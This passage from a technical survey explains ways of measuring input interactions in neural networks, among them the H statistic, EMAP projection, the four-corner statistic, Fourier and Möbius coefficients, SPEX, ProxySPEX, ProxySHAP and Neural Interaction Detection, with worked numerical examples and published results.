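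*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* gives the range of H as 0 to 1, while *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) states that it can exceed 1. The upper limit holds for independent inputs, but correlated inputs can push H above it. Suppose two sensors always agree, reading −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and a network computes x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)². The squared term is zero for every record, so the joint partial dependence is just x₁ and the denominator is 2. The separate partial dependences average over mismatched readings, where the squared term is not zero, which makes the numerator 8/3. H, the square root of their ratio, is then 1.15.

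*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that no agreed threshold separates a strong interaction from a weak one. Analysts often compute H on a random subset of records to save time, which makes the estimate less stable. Friedman and Popescu judge significance by refitting the model to artificial data without interactions, a procedure summarised in *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017). Refitting is rarely practical for a large neural network.

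H measures the strength of an interaction but not its form, which a plot of PD_jk can show. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* also recommends such plots as a check on H. In its application, the pair with the largest H (0.535) also showed a strong interaction in its plot.

Heiß and colleagues instead sort pairwise interactions into types by comparing the local effects of x₁ in different intervals. For an interaction such as x₁x₂², the curve relating these effects to the other input is the same in every interval. For x₁² exp(x₃), the curve keeps its shape but changes in scale. For sin(πx₁x₄), the shape also changes, so the interaction needs a full two-dimensional description. The method assumes that higher-order interactions are weak.

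### Testing two groups of inputs with EMAP

An analyst may suspect an interaction between two large groups of inputs, such as text and images, rather than between two single inputs. Researchers often inferred that a model combined text and images if it beat a simpler model that could not. To test this on the trained model itself, Hessel and Lee (2020) compared a text-and-image classifier with the closest additive function, which sums a text term and an image term. They called this method empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP).

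EMAP treats N texts and N images as the rows and columns of a large factorial grid:

1. Run the classifier on all N² combinations of a text and an image, and record the logits.
2. Average the logits over all images for each text, over all texts for each image, and over the whole table.
3. For each original pair, compute the text's mean plus the image's mean minus the grand mean. This is the projected logit.
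4. Score the original and the projected logits against the correct labels.

Hessel and Lee illustrate the calculation with three pairs and one logit per pair. The rows are texts, the columns are images, and the original pairs lie on the diagonal.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
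| Column mean | 0.2 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

For the first pair, the projected logit is −0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.8. The logits of the three original pairs change from −1.3 to −0.8, from 3.0 to 2.1, and from 0.7 to 0.5.

No additive function fits the full table better. The squared error is convex in the text scores and image scores, so any point where its derivatives are zero is a minimum, and the row and column means satisfy that condition. The minimizing scores are unique up to adding a constant to every text score and subtracting it from every image score, which leaves the projected logits unchanged.

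The N² runs require a lot of compute for a large dataset, so when necessary, Hessel and Lee apply the method repeatedly to random samples of about 500 pairs. Each sample still takes 250,000 runs.

They first checked EMAP on tasks that require interaction. In a synthetic task, the label depended on whether the dot product of two vectors was positive. Projection reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 percent, close to guessing. They also tested LXMERT, a pretrained network for text and images, on VQA 2.0 and GQA, two image-question datasets that their designers had balanced to discourage shortcuts. After projection, its accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 percent on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3 to 41.0 percent on GQA.

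The results were very different on seven tasks with social media posts. The table compares a linear model, the best model that can use interactions between text and image, and the same model after projection.

| Task | Measure | Linear | Best interactive | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
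| Instagram: contextual relation | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: relation of image to text | Weighted F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: popularity | Accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 600 posts | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | Accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

AUC and F1 are alternatives to accuracy, and higher is better for all three. Only one task shows a clear loss, of 2.4 points. The last row shows why comparing two models can mislead. The interactive model beats the linear one by 4.8 points, but it keeps nearly all of that gain without any interaction between text and image. Since the projection allows any function of the text and any function of the image, the improvement must come mainly from how the model processes each one separately.

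### Accuracy loss and residual size

A classifier can be non-additive even when its accuracy does not change. In the three-pair example, the interaction accounts for 34 percent of the variation in the table, but every original pair's logit keeps its sign, so no prediction changes.

The same is true of the logical function AND, which outputs 1 only when two binary inputs are both 1. Its additive projection gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and a threshold of 0.5 recovers all four correct labels. EMAP would therefore find no loss of accuracy, even though AND has a mixed difference of 1. Hessel and Lee report that an additive classifier can reproduce 14 of the 16 logical functions of one text feature and one image feature. With three features on each side, they sampled more than five million random logical circuits and found none that an additive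 classifier could reproduce.

The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction, because a small residual changes a prediction if the logit is close to the threshold. If the changes correct as many predictions as they spoil, accuracy stays the same. Hessel and Lee checked for this by counting how often a model and its projection chose the same label. They agreed on more than 95 percent of examples in six of the seven tasks, so few changes could have cancelled out. In the remaining task they agreed on 85.5 percent, but retraining the model with a different random seed changed more predictions than the projection did, leaving only 75.5 percent of labels the same.

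Comparing accuracy before and after projection shows whether interactions help on a particular dataset. An analyst who wants to know how a network works needs the residuals, which measure how much its outputs depend on interactions, including on mismatched pairs that never occur in the data. The N² runs for EMAP already provide these residuals.

### Later uses of EMAP

These figures describe classifiers from 2020 and are now mainly of historical interest, but later researchers used the projection. In *MULTIVIZ*, a toolkit for inspecting models with several kinds of input, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) subtract the projection from the output and treat the remainder as the part that combines text and image. They also include DIME, an extension that visualises the separate and combined parts for a single example. They caution that the required averages may not scale beyond two kinds of input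 and propose second derivatives as an alternative.

*Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) also uses information theory to study whether models combine text and images. It divides the information behind a model's decisions into parts, including one available only from the text and one, called synergy, available only from text and image together. As in 2020, the answer depends heavily on the benchmark. Averaged over 20 vision-language models, synergy was larger than the text-only part on MMBench, MMStar and POPE. On MMMU, PMC-VQA and Reefknot, the text-only part exceeded 60 percent.

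A high synergy score is not enough to show an interaction in the sense used here, however, because additive functions can also produce synergy. For example, the sum of two fair coins, each counted as 0 or 1, is additive. Either coin alone provides 0.5 bits of information about the sum, and both together provide 1.5 bits, so at least 0.5 bits are synergy.

### The four-corner statistic

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, tests one input against all the others together. Take two data points, x and z, and exchange their values of input i. The statistic is

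Q_i(x, z) = f(x) − f(x with z_i) − f(z with x_i) + f(z).

This is a mixed difference that treats all inputs except input i as a single second input. For f = x₁x₂ + x₃, let x = (3, 2, 5) and z = (1, 1, 0). Exchanging the first values gives (1, 2, 5) and (3, 1, 0), so Q₁ = 11 − 7 − 3 + 1 = 2. Exchanging the third values instead gives Q₃ = 11 − 6 − 6 + 1 = 0, as expected, because x₃ does not interact with the other inputs.

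Di Cecco proves that if all combinations of input values are possible, a function is additive if and only if Q_i is zero for every input and every pair of points. If the function is additive, its terms cancel, as in any mixed difference. For the converse, fix a reference point c. If Q_i(x, c) is zero, replacing x_i with c_i changes the output by an amount that depends only on x_i. Replacing the inputs one at a time turns x into c, so f(x) equals f(c) plus a sum of these single-input changes, which is an additive function.

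Computing each Q_i takes four forward passes through the network. Two of them, f(x) and f(z), are the same for every i, so one pair of points needs 2d + 2 passes to cover all d inputs. Because the points are a finite distance apart, the statistic also works for ReLU networks, whose second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

Di Cecco averages Q_i² over many pairs of points to get a single number for input i. If the inputs are independent, this average divided by 4 Var(f) equals T_i − S_i, the share of variance from all interactions that involve input i. Like the total index T_i, this share does not identify the other inputs involved. Di Cecco describes an eight-point version for chosen pairs of inputs but does not test it.

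In a small network trained on house prices in 20,433 Californian districts, the averages were largest for latitude (0.90) and longitude (0.87), which fits the strong joint effect of location on price. The next largest were for the average numbers of bedrooms (0.66) and rooms (0.59). Di Cecco points out that these two variables have some extreme values, which can dominate an average of squares. Like other independent replacements, an exchange can also pair one city's latitude with another's longitude.

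Di Cecco tested the method only on small networks and tabular data, mostly as a training penalty that discourages interactions. The largest dataset was the Californian one, and none had more than 13 inputs. Applying the method to text would raise another problem, because swapping the fifth words of two sentences will often produce nonsense.

### A full factorial experiment on a language-model agent

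The inputs in a factorial design can also be whole blocks of a prompt. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) studied agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps. The prompt could include instructions for any of five components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu tested all 32 combinations on 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and scored the answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer.

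A sum of five main effects accounted for 91.6 percent of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding all ten pairwise interactions raised this to 93.7 percent. Because the design is balanced, these percentages split the variance as Sobol indices do. Pairs contribute 2.1 percent, and interactions of three or more components contribute 6.3 percent. When Liu left out one combination at a time and predicted its score, the model with only main effects predicted better than the model with pairs (an R squared of 0.872 against 0.748). Liu concludes that the components' effects are mostly additive.

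That conclusion depends on tool use, which alone accounts for 86 percent of the variance. Part of its effect has little to do with tools, because the tool instructions included the command for submitting an answer, as Liu acknowledges. Among the 16 combinations that include tool use, main effects explain about 37 percent of the variance and interactions explain about 63 percent. Much of that may be noise, because the standard deviation of these 16 scores is 0.040, and a single combination varied by 0.027 to 0.049 between random seeds in Liu's repeated runs.

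The largest interaction that Liu reports involves tool use, structured reasoning and reflection.

| Other components | Without tool use | With tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.047 | 0.284 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.099 | 0.217 |
| Reflection | 0.050 | 0.212 |
| Both | 0.054 | 0.271 |
| Mixed difference | −0.048 | 0.126 |

With tool use, structured reasoning and reflection each lower the score by about 0.07 alone, but by only 0.013 together. The three-way interaction is the difference between the two mixed differences. Liu estimates it at 0.175, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352.

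Liu calls this result exploratory, and the other data in the study also cast doubt on it. The four scores with tool use, averaged over ten seeds, have a mixed difference of only 0.045. The corresponding scores for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, from a single seed, give a three-way interaction of −0.054. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, Liu found a value close to zero.

Liu's term "cross-component interference" is also broader than interaction, because it covers every case in which adding a component lowers the score. Adding planning lowered the score by 0.033 on average, but a purely additive function in which planning has a negative effect would produce the same result. A reversal, like the one with "not" and "bad", is better evidence of interaction. For example, structured reasoning lowered the score by 0.067 when added to tool use alone and raised it by 0.094 when added to planning,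 tool use and reflection together. However, Liu picked this example from 325 comparisons, and none of the 20 largest was individually significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A full factorial design can be used to estimate every interaction among the chosen components, but with n components the agent must answer every test question 2ⁿ times.

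## Finding unknown interactions among many tokens

A mixed difference or a factorial grid requires the analyst to name the inputs to test. An analyst who doesn't already suspect certain inputs has too many combinations to try. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five.

Testing every pair of words in a 100-word text is still possible if the rest of the text stays visible. It takes 5,051 runs: one with the whole text, 100 with one word hidden and 4,950 with two words hidden. Extending this to groups of five would take about 79 million runs and would still test each group only with the rest of the text visible. Testing every possible masking would take 2¹⁰⁰ runs, or about 10³⁰.

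Methods for long inputs assume that only a few groups of tokens matter. They run the network on thousands of masked versions of the input, fit a simpler proxy model to the outputs, and read the interactions from the proxy. As before, f(S) is the output with only the tokens in S visible. A "token" here can be any unit that the analyst masks, such as a word or a sentence.

### Möbius, OR and Fourier coefficients

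The mixed difference extends to a set T of any size:

Δ_T(C) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) f(C ∪ L), summing over every subset L of T.

Here |T| is the number of tokens in T, and C is the context, the set of other tokens that stay visible. For a pair, this is the four-term formula used so far, and for a triple it has eight terms.

The Möbius coefficient m(T) is the mixed difference of T with every other token hidden. Summing m(T) over all subsets T of S, including the empty set, gives f(S). A coefficient enters this sum only when all its tokens are visible, so it is also called an AND interaction.

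An OR coefficient enters the sum when at least one of its tokens is visible, so OR coefficients suit redundant information. Suppose three sentences each state the answer to a question, and the output is 2 if any is visible and 0 otherwise. A single OR coefficient of 2 describes this function, while the Möbius version needs seven coefficients: 2 for each sentence, −2 for each pair and 2 for the triple. The OR coefficient of a token set T equals, up to sign, the mixed difference for T with every other token visible.

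The Fourier coefficient uses all the contexts at once:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| f(S), summing over all 2ⁿ sets S.

F(T) is the average output over all maskings, after reversing the sign of every output for which S contains an odd number of tokens from T. Summing F(T) over all T with the same signs recovers the function: f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| F(T).

In an invented example, a review classifier is given the sentence "her acting never fails to impress". The logit for "positive" is 1 when "never" and "fails" are both masked, −1 when only "fails" is masked, −1.5 when only "never" is masked, and 2 when neither is masked.

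| Set | f | Möbius | OR | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| "never" | −1 | −2 | 3.5 | −0.375 |
| "fails" | −1.5 | −2.5 | 3 | −0.125 |
| Both | 2 | 5.5 | −5.5 | 1.375 |

The joint Möbius coefficient is the mixed difference, 2 + 1 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5, and the joint Fourier coefficient is a quarter of it. In general, Kang and colleagues show that (−2)^|T| F(T) is the mixed difference of T averaged over all contexts, known as the Banzhaf interaction index. Butler and colleagues' conversion table gives −2F(T) instead, which is correct for single tokens but would give −2.75 here instead of 5.5.

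All these quantities contain the same joint effect when the input has only two words, because there is no other context, but they can differ in a long review. The Möbius coefficient measures how "never" and "fails" interact when every other word is masked. The OR coefficient measures how they interact when every other word is present. The Fourier coefficient measures how they interact on average when about half of the other words are masked.

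One practical advantage of Fourier coefficients is that their squares, excluding the empty set's, add up to the variance of the output when each token is kept or masked with equal probability. Like Sobol indices, the squares therefore show how much of the variance comes from each token or group of tokens. In the example, they are 0.14 for "never", 0.02 for "fails" and 1.89 for the pair, so main effects account for only about 8 percent of the variance.

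Second, Fourier coefficients are less sensitive to noise. A Möbius coefficient of order five adds and subtracts 32 outputs, so their errors accumulate, while a Fourier coefficient averages over all maskings. Kang and colleagues report that one of their earlier algorithms, which searched for Möbius coefficients directly, failed in practice because of this amplified noise. They instead search for Fourier coefficients and convert them afterwards.

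### Dividing a joint effect among tokens

Many explanation methods give each token a single score. The best known is the Shapley value, a token's average effect on the output when tokens become visible one at a time in random order. For example, "never" changes the logit by −2 if it comes first and by 3.5 if it comes after "fails", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.25 for "fails".

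*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) gives an equivalent formula that divides each set's Möbius coefficient equally among its tokens. The score for "never" is then −2 + 5.5/2 = 0.75. Both words have positive scores, although each lowers the logit when it appears alone, and the scores don't show that the words interact.

Interaction indices keep joint effects separate up to a maximum order chosen by the analyst, and divide any effect above that order among smaller sets. The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices both assign the full 5.5 to the "never fails" pair when the maximum order is two, and both reduce to Shapley values when it is one.

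They differ when an effect involves more tokens than the maximum order. Suppose the maximum order is two, and an output is 6 when three words are all visible and 0 otherwise.

- Shapley-Taylor divides the third-order coefficient equally among the three pairs, so each pair receives 2 and single words receive 0.
- Faith-Shap chooses the scores that best fit the outputs while matching them exactly when all the words are masked and when all are visible. Each pair receives 3 and each word receives −1.

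Both sets of scores add up to 6. With two words visible, the true output is 0, but Shapley-Taylor predicts 2 and Faith-Shap predicts 1. Faith-Shap also wrongly predicts −1 with one word visible, but its total squared error is still lower, at 6 instead of 12. It achieves this by giving every word a negative score, even though no word ever lowers the output. An analyst therefore cannot tell from either index's pairwise scores whether an effect comes from a pair or a larger group.

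### Faithfulness

Because a proxy replaces the network in the analysis, the analyst needs to know how well the two agree. The usual measure is faithfulness, the R squared of the proxy's predictions f̂ on maskings that played no part in the fit:

R² = 1 − Σ (f̂(S) − f(S))² / Σ (f(S) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the mean output. A perfect proxy scores 1, and one that always predicts the mean scores 0. In the "never fails" example, the best proxy without an interaction scores 0.08.

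The faithfulness score can also be negative. Suppose we predict the logit by starting at 1 and adding the Shapley value of each visible word. The predictions are correct when neither word or both words are visible, but they are 1.75 and 1.25 for the single words, where the true values are −1 and −1.5. This gives a faithfulness of −0.85. Shapley values have to add up to the difference in logit between the fully masked and the complete text, but they don't have to predict the logit when only some of the words are visible. Kang and colleagues measured an average faithfulness of −17.31 for Shapley values on reviews of more than 1,000 words.

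Faithfulness is an average over random maskings, which hide about half of the tokens. A high score shows that the proxy predicts the network's outputs on such texts, but the proxy may still be inaccurate near the original text, because only a negligible share of the maskings hide just a few tokens.

### SPEX

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, assumes that the Fourier coefficients are sparse, meaning that nearly all 2ⁿ of them are close to zero, and that the large ones belong to small sets of tokens. It chooses maskings that make it possible to identify the large coefficients from the model's outputs without testing the sets one by one.

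SPEX designs its masks by giving each token a random eight-bit code. For each of the 256 possible eight-bit patterns, it runs the network with every token masked except those whose codes share a 1 with the pattern in an odd number of positions.

**Aliasing.** A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs produces only 256 numbers, so each number is a sum of many of the original coefficients. SPEX combines the codes of all the tokens in a set by exclusive-or, which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different bits. The coefficients of sets with the same combined code are added into the same number. If the coefficients are sparse, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.

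In a small example with two-bit codes, "never" has the code 01, "fails" has 10, and a third word, "to", which has no effect on the classifier, has 11. The first masking keeps no words, and the other three keep "never" and "to", "fails" and "to", and "never" and "fails". The outputs, in that order, are 1, −1, −1.5 and 2. The number for the combined code 11 is (1 + 1 + 1.5 + 2)/4 = 1.375. This is the sum of the coefficient of "to" and the coefficient of the pair "never" and "fails", so the analyst does not yet know which of the two is large.

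**Shifts.** SPEX repeats the maskings after switching a chosen group of tokens, so that hidden ones become visible and visible ones hidden. This reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of the switched tokens. In the example, switching "never" in all four maskings gives outputs of −1, 1, 2 and −1.5, and the number for code 11 becomes −1.375. The sign has changed, so the large coefficient belongs to a set that contains "never", which must be the pair. (With three words, these eight runs are all the possible maskings, so the example saves nothing. The saving comes with longer texts.)

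Switching each token separately would take 100 shifts for 100 words. SPEX instead switches groups of tokens chosen using a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communication. This code can locate up to t errors in an n-bit message from about t × log₂(n) yes-or-no checks. In SPEX, the tokens in the interaction correspond to the errors, and the sign changes correspond to the results of the checks.

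Small coefficients in the same sum act as noise and can make some signs wrong. Basic decoding still succeeds if the number of wrong signs plus the number of tokens in the interaction is at most t. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, so basic decoding can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. They also use a decoder that tolerates more errors by treating signs from values near zero as uncertain.

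SPEX uses three independent sets of codes. After it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from every sum that contains it. A sum that contained two large coefficients may then contain only one, which SPEX can decode in the next round. SPEX stops when it finds no more coefficients.

The number of runs is approximately

3 × 2⁸ × 5 × log₂(n),

or about 25,500 for 100 tokens. The real number is higher because BCH codes come in fixed sizes. For 93 to 215 tokens, the code needs 40 shifts. Together with the unshifted maskings, that makes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 runs. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 43,008, only 37 percent more. For very short texts the method has no advantage, since 14 tokens have only 16,384 maskings in total.

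Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small model fine-tuned for sentiment, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. DROP's questions require operations such as counting or sorting facts from a paragraph. The table compares the faithfulness of SPEX with that of two regressions, one with main effects only and one that also includes every pairwise interaction. A dash means that the pairwise regression required too much computation to run.

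| Data | SPEX | Main effects | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.44 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

Interactions clearly matter on these tasks, but most of the gain on shorter texts comes from pairs. On HotpotQA, plain pairwise regression did slightly better than SPEX. Kang and colleagues suggest fitting all the Fourier terms up to a chosen order directly when the text is short enough. The main benefit of SPEX is therefore that it still works on long texts.

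SPEX's proxies for long texts are also incomplete. For the longest reviews, SPEX kept an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than one for every ten words, and left 29 percent of the variance unexplained. An interaction missing from a proxy may still exist in the network.

### ProxySPEX

Running a large model tens of thousands of times per text takes a lot of compute. Butler and colleagues reduce the number of runs by also assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If a group of tokens has a large Fourier coefficient, smaller groups inside it should too.

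To test this, they took 20 examples each from film reviews and image captions and ran SPEX until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9. For each of the largest coefficients, they removed each token in turn from its set and computed the fraction of the resulting sets that were also among the largest. For example, if the largest coefficients belong to the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.875. The last score is 0.5 because {1} is on the list and {3} is not. On both tasks, the average was consistently above 0.8.

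This measure is generous, because every main effect scores 1 whenever the empty set is on the list. Butler and colleagues also report a stricter measure, the share of sets whose subsets are all on the list. This share falls as the list gets longer, though they still interpret it as supporting the hierarchy. Both tests used small encoder models and only examples that a sparse proxy could fit well, so the evidence is weaker for language models that generate answers.

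ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Draw maskings at random, with each token kept or hidden with equal probability, and run the network on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree divides the maskings according to whether one token is visible, then divides each part according to another token, and so on. Boosting adds many trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.
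3. Convert the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keep the largest. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set on the reviews and captions.
4. Optionally, estimate the retained coefficients again by regression on the same outputs, if cross-validation shows that this reduces the error.

The conversion starts at the leaves of each tree and works up. At every split, it takes half the sum and half the difference of the two branches. Suppose a tree splits first on "never" and then on "fails". In the branch without "never", the output is 1 without "fails" and −1.5 with it, which gives a constant of −0.25 and a coefficient of 1.25 for "fails". In the branch with "never", the output is −1 without "fails" and 2 with it, which gives a constant of 0.5 and a coefficient of −1.5. Half the difference between the two "fails" coefficients is (1.25 + 1.5)/2 = 1.375, the joint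 coefficient from the first table.

Trees suit hierarchical functions because the fitting procedure first splits on the token that reduces the error most on its own, then searches within each branch for the next split. If "never" has a main effect, the procedure is likely to split on it early, which then reveals that "fails" has a different effect in each branch.

Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂(n) maskings, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 tokens. They compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with a LASSO that contained only main effects. A LASSO is a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to zero. The data were reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA examples of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images. The paper describes the question-answering models inconsistently, as Llama models with 8 billion parameters in the main text and as a Llama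 model with 3 billion in the appendix.

ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25 percent more faithful than the LASSO on average. The LASSO stopped improving as the number of maskings grew, as one would expect if the remaining variance came from interactions. On reviews and captions, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. It was only about three times faster on reviews and five times faster on captions, because fitting the trees also takes time. The masking budgets were small, and SPEX was competitive with the LASSO only at the larger ones.

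The proxies also differed in a more practical test, finding the set of tokens whose removal would change the output most. The LASSO picks the tokens with the largest coefficients, while ProxySPEX can account for redundancy between two sentences, where removing one has little effect until the other is removed too. Removing the tokens ProxySPEX chose changed the output more than removing the LASSO's on all four datasets. Butler and colleagues have also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads instead of input tokens.

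### Correcting the proxy's errors

An interaction in a proxy is not necessarily an interaction in the network. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, try to correct for the difference. Their method, ProxySHAP, uses the fact that Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices are linear, so the index of a sum of two functions is the sum of their indices:

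index of f = index of f̂ + index of (f − f̂).

ProxySHAP computes the first part exactly from boosted trees. Each leaf of a tree requires some tokens to be visible and others to be hidden, and its contribution to an index depends only on the number of each. This avoids ProxySPEX's Fourier conversion, whose computation can grow exponentially with tree depth. In any tree proxy, tokens can interact only if they all appear on one path through a tree, so trees of depth three cannot contain an interaction of order four.

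ProxySHAP estimates the second part from the proxy's errors on the sampled maskings. This removes bias but adds noise. Thies and colleagues prove that, for Shapley interactions of order k ≥ 2 among n tokens, the variance of such an estimate can grow in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of maskings. For 100 tokens, n^(k−1) is 100 for pairs, 10,000 for triples and 100 million for groups of five. They recommend the correction for inputs of fewer than 30 tokens, or when the number of maskings is far larger than n^(k−1).

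On 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated the indices more accurately than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression method. Thies and colleagues note that many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which may favour a tree proxy, but ProxySHAP also did better on other kinds of models. On CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the inputs had about 60 to 72 units, and the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the result. For texts of a hundred words or more, analysts will usually have to use the uncorrected proxy.

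Heidari and colleagues use a different proxy, a tensor network, which stores the table of 2ⁿ Möbius coefficients as a chain or tree of small linked tables. They show that if a proxy is wrong by at most ε on every masking, an index of order k is wrong by at most 2^k × ε. The bound is 2ε for a Shapley value, 4ε for a pairwise index and 32ε for a group of five. These guarantees require a limit on the proxy's worst error, but faithfulness measures only its average squared error. A proxy with an R squared of 0.95 could still be badly wrong on the few maskings that determine a particular interaction.

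### The number of visible tokens

Random maskings also restrict the contexts in which an interaction is measured. For any pair in a text of 100 words, about 49 of the other 98 words are visible on average, and usually between 39 and 59, so contexts close to the complete text almost never occur.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, found that this range may be unrepresentative. They average the mixed difference of a pair over all contexts with exactly m other visible inputs, and call m the order of the interaction. (This report uses "order" differently, since only two inputs interact whatever m is.) The unweighted average of these values over all m is the Shapley interaction index.

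The averages were large when m was small or close to its maximum, and much smaller in between. This pattern appeared across image, text and other networks, including four transformer architectures on three text datasets. Deng and colleagues explain it by the number of possible contexts, which is greatest for intermediate m. According to their analysis, this variety makes the training signal for intermediate-m interactions unstable, so networks learn them poorly.

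Cancellation between contexts could also produce part of this pattern, since there is only one context to average when m is 0 or all the other inputs are visible. Suppose a pair's mixed difference is 1 when a certain third word is hidden and −1 when it is visible. The average is 1 with no context, −1 with the full context and 0 halfway between, even though the pair interacts equally strongly in every context.

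On either explanation, a proxy fitted to random maskings may understate how strongly two words interact in the complete text. LIME, an older method that fits a sparse linear model, gives more weight to maskings that hide few words. Using the same weighting in an interaction proxy would measure interactions in text closer to the original, but in fewer contexts.

### When sparsity or hierarchy fails

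Parity is the clearest case where hierarchy fails. Suppose the output is 1 if an even number of five particular words are visible and −1 if the number is odd. A sentence with several negations comes close to this, because each visible "not" reverses the meaning. The parity function's only nonzero Fourier coefficient is 1, for the group of all five words, so it has no main effects or smaller interactions in the Fourier sense.

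Every pair among the five words still interacts, as the definition of a fifth-order interaction requires. The mixed difference of a pair is 4 or −4, depending on whether an even or odd number of the other three words is visible. Its average over all contexts is zero, so the Fourier coefficients of the smaller groups are zero.

SPEX can find this interaction, because the function is perfectly sparse and the group is within the limit of five tokens. Boosted trees would probably miss it, because no single word reduces the error, so the first four splits are chosen from the 100 words by chance. In simulations, Butler and colleagues found that boosted trees performed poorly on functions built from ten random groups of five with no lower-order terms. When they added every subset of those groups, boosted trees outperformed a LASSO, a random forest and a small neural network.

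Functions can also be sparse in one representation and not in another. Parity among five words has one non-zero Fourier coefficient but 32 non-zero Möbius coefficients. Suppose instead that a model answers a question correctly only when five sentences are all visible, so the output is 1 with all five and 0 otherwise. This function has one non-zero Möbius coefficient but 32 non-zero Fourier coefficients, all of size 1/32. The fifth-order term accounts for only 3 percent of the variance, compared with 16 percent for the main effects and 32 percent for the pairs. A proxy that keeps only the largest coefficients may therefore report many pairs instead of the one group of five. The maskings also contain little information about this group, since only one in 32 keeps all five sentences, and with ten required sentences it would be one in 1,024.

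Poor faithfulness can indicate that an assumption has failed, but not which interactions are missing. The list of interactions may also be incomplete when faithfulness is high. For example, suppose an output equals the square of the number of visible words in a 100-word text. Each of the 4,950 pairs of words has a mixed difference of 2 in every context, so the interactions are not sparse, yet they account for only 0.5 percent of the variance over random maskings. A proxy with only main effects would have a faithfulness of 0.995, and an analyst who relied on that number would wrongly conclude that the words do not interact.

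## Estimating input interactions from weights and gradients

Masking uses only a network's outputs, but an analyst who also has the weights can examine how the network computes them. This can take far fewer runs than masking, and some methods need no altered text.

### Neural Interaction Detection

In their 2017 paper, Tsang and colleagues show that the paths of interacting inputs in a feedforward network must meet at a common hidden unit, and they use this result to search for interactions. Nearly all the weights in a trained network are non-zero, so nearly all paths meet somewhere. Their method, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), therefore ranks sets of inputs by how strongly they connect to the same unit. To keep the search fast, NID uses only units in the first hidden layer.

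For a set of inputs I and a hidden unit r, the strength is

strength_r(I) = z_r × min |w_ri|, taking the smallest value over the inputs i in I.

Here w_ri is the weight from input i to unit r, and z_r estimates the unit's influence on the output. Multiplying the absolute weights along each path from the unit to the output and adding up the products gives z_r.

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃). It feeds two units in the second layer with weights 1 and −0.5, and these feed the output with weights 1 and 2. Then z is 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

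| Inputs | Smallest absolute weight | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 2 | 4 |
| x₁, x₃ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₂, x₃ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.5 | 1 |

The minimum makes the strength zero if any input in the set has a weight of zero. The arithmetic mean of weights 3 and 0 would be 1.5, even though the second input has no effect on the unit. Tsang and colleagues compared six kinds of average on ten synthetic functions, and the minimum ranked more true interactions ahead of the first false one than any of the others did.

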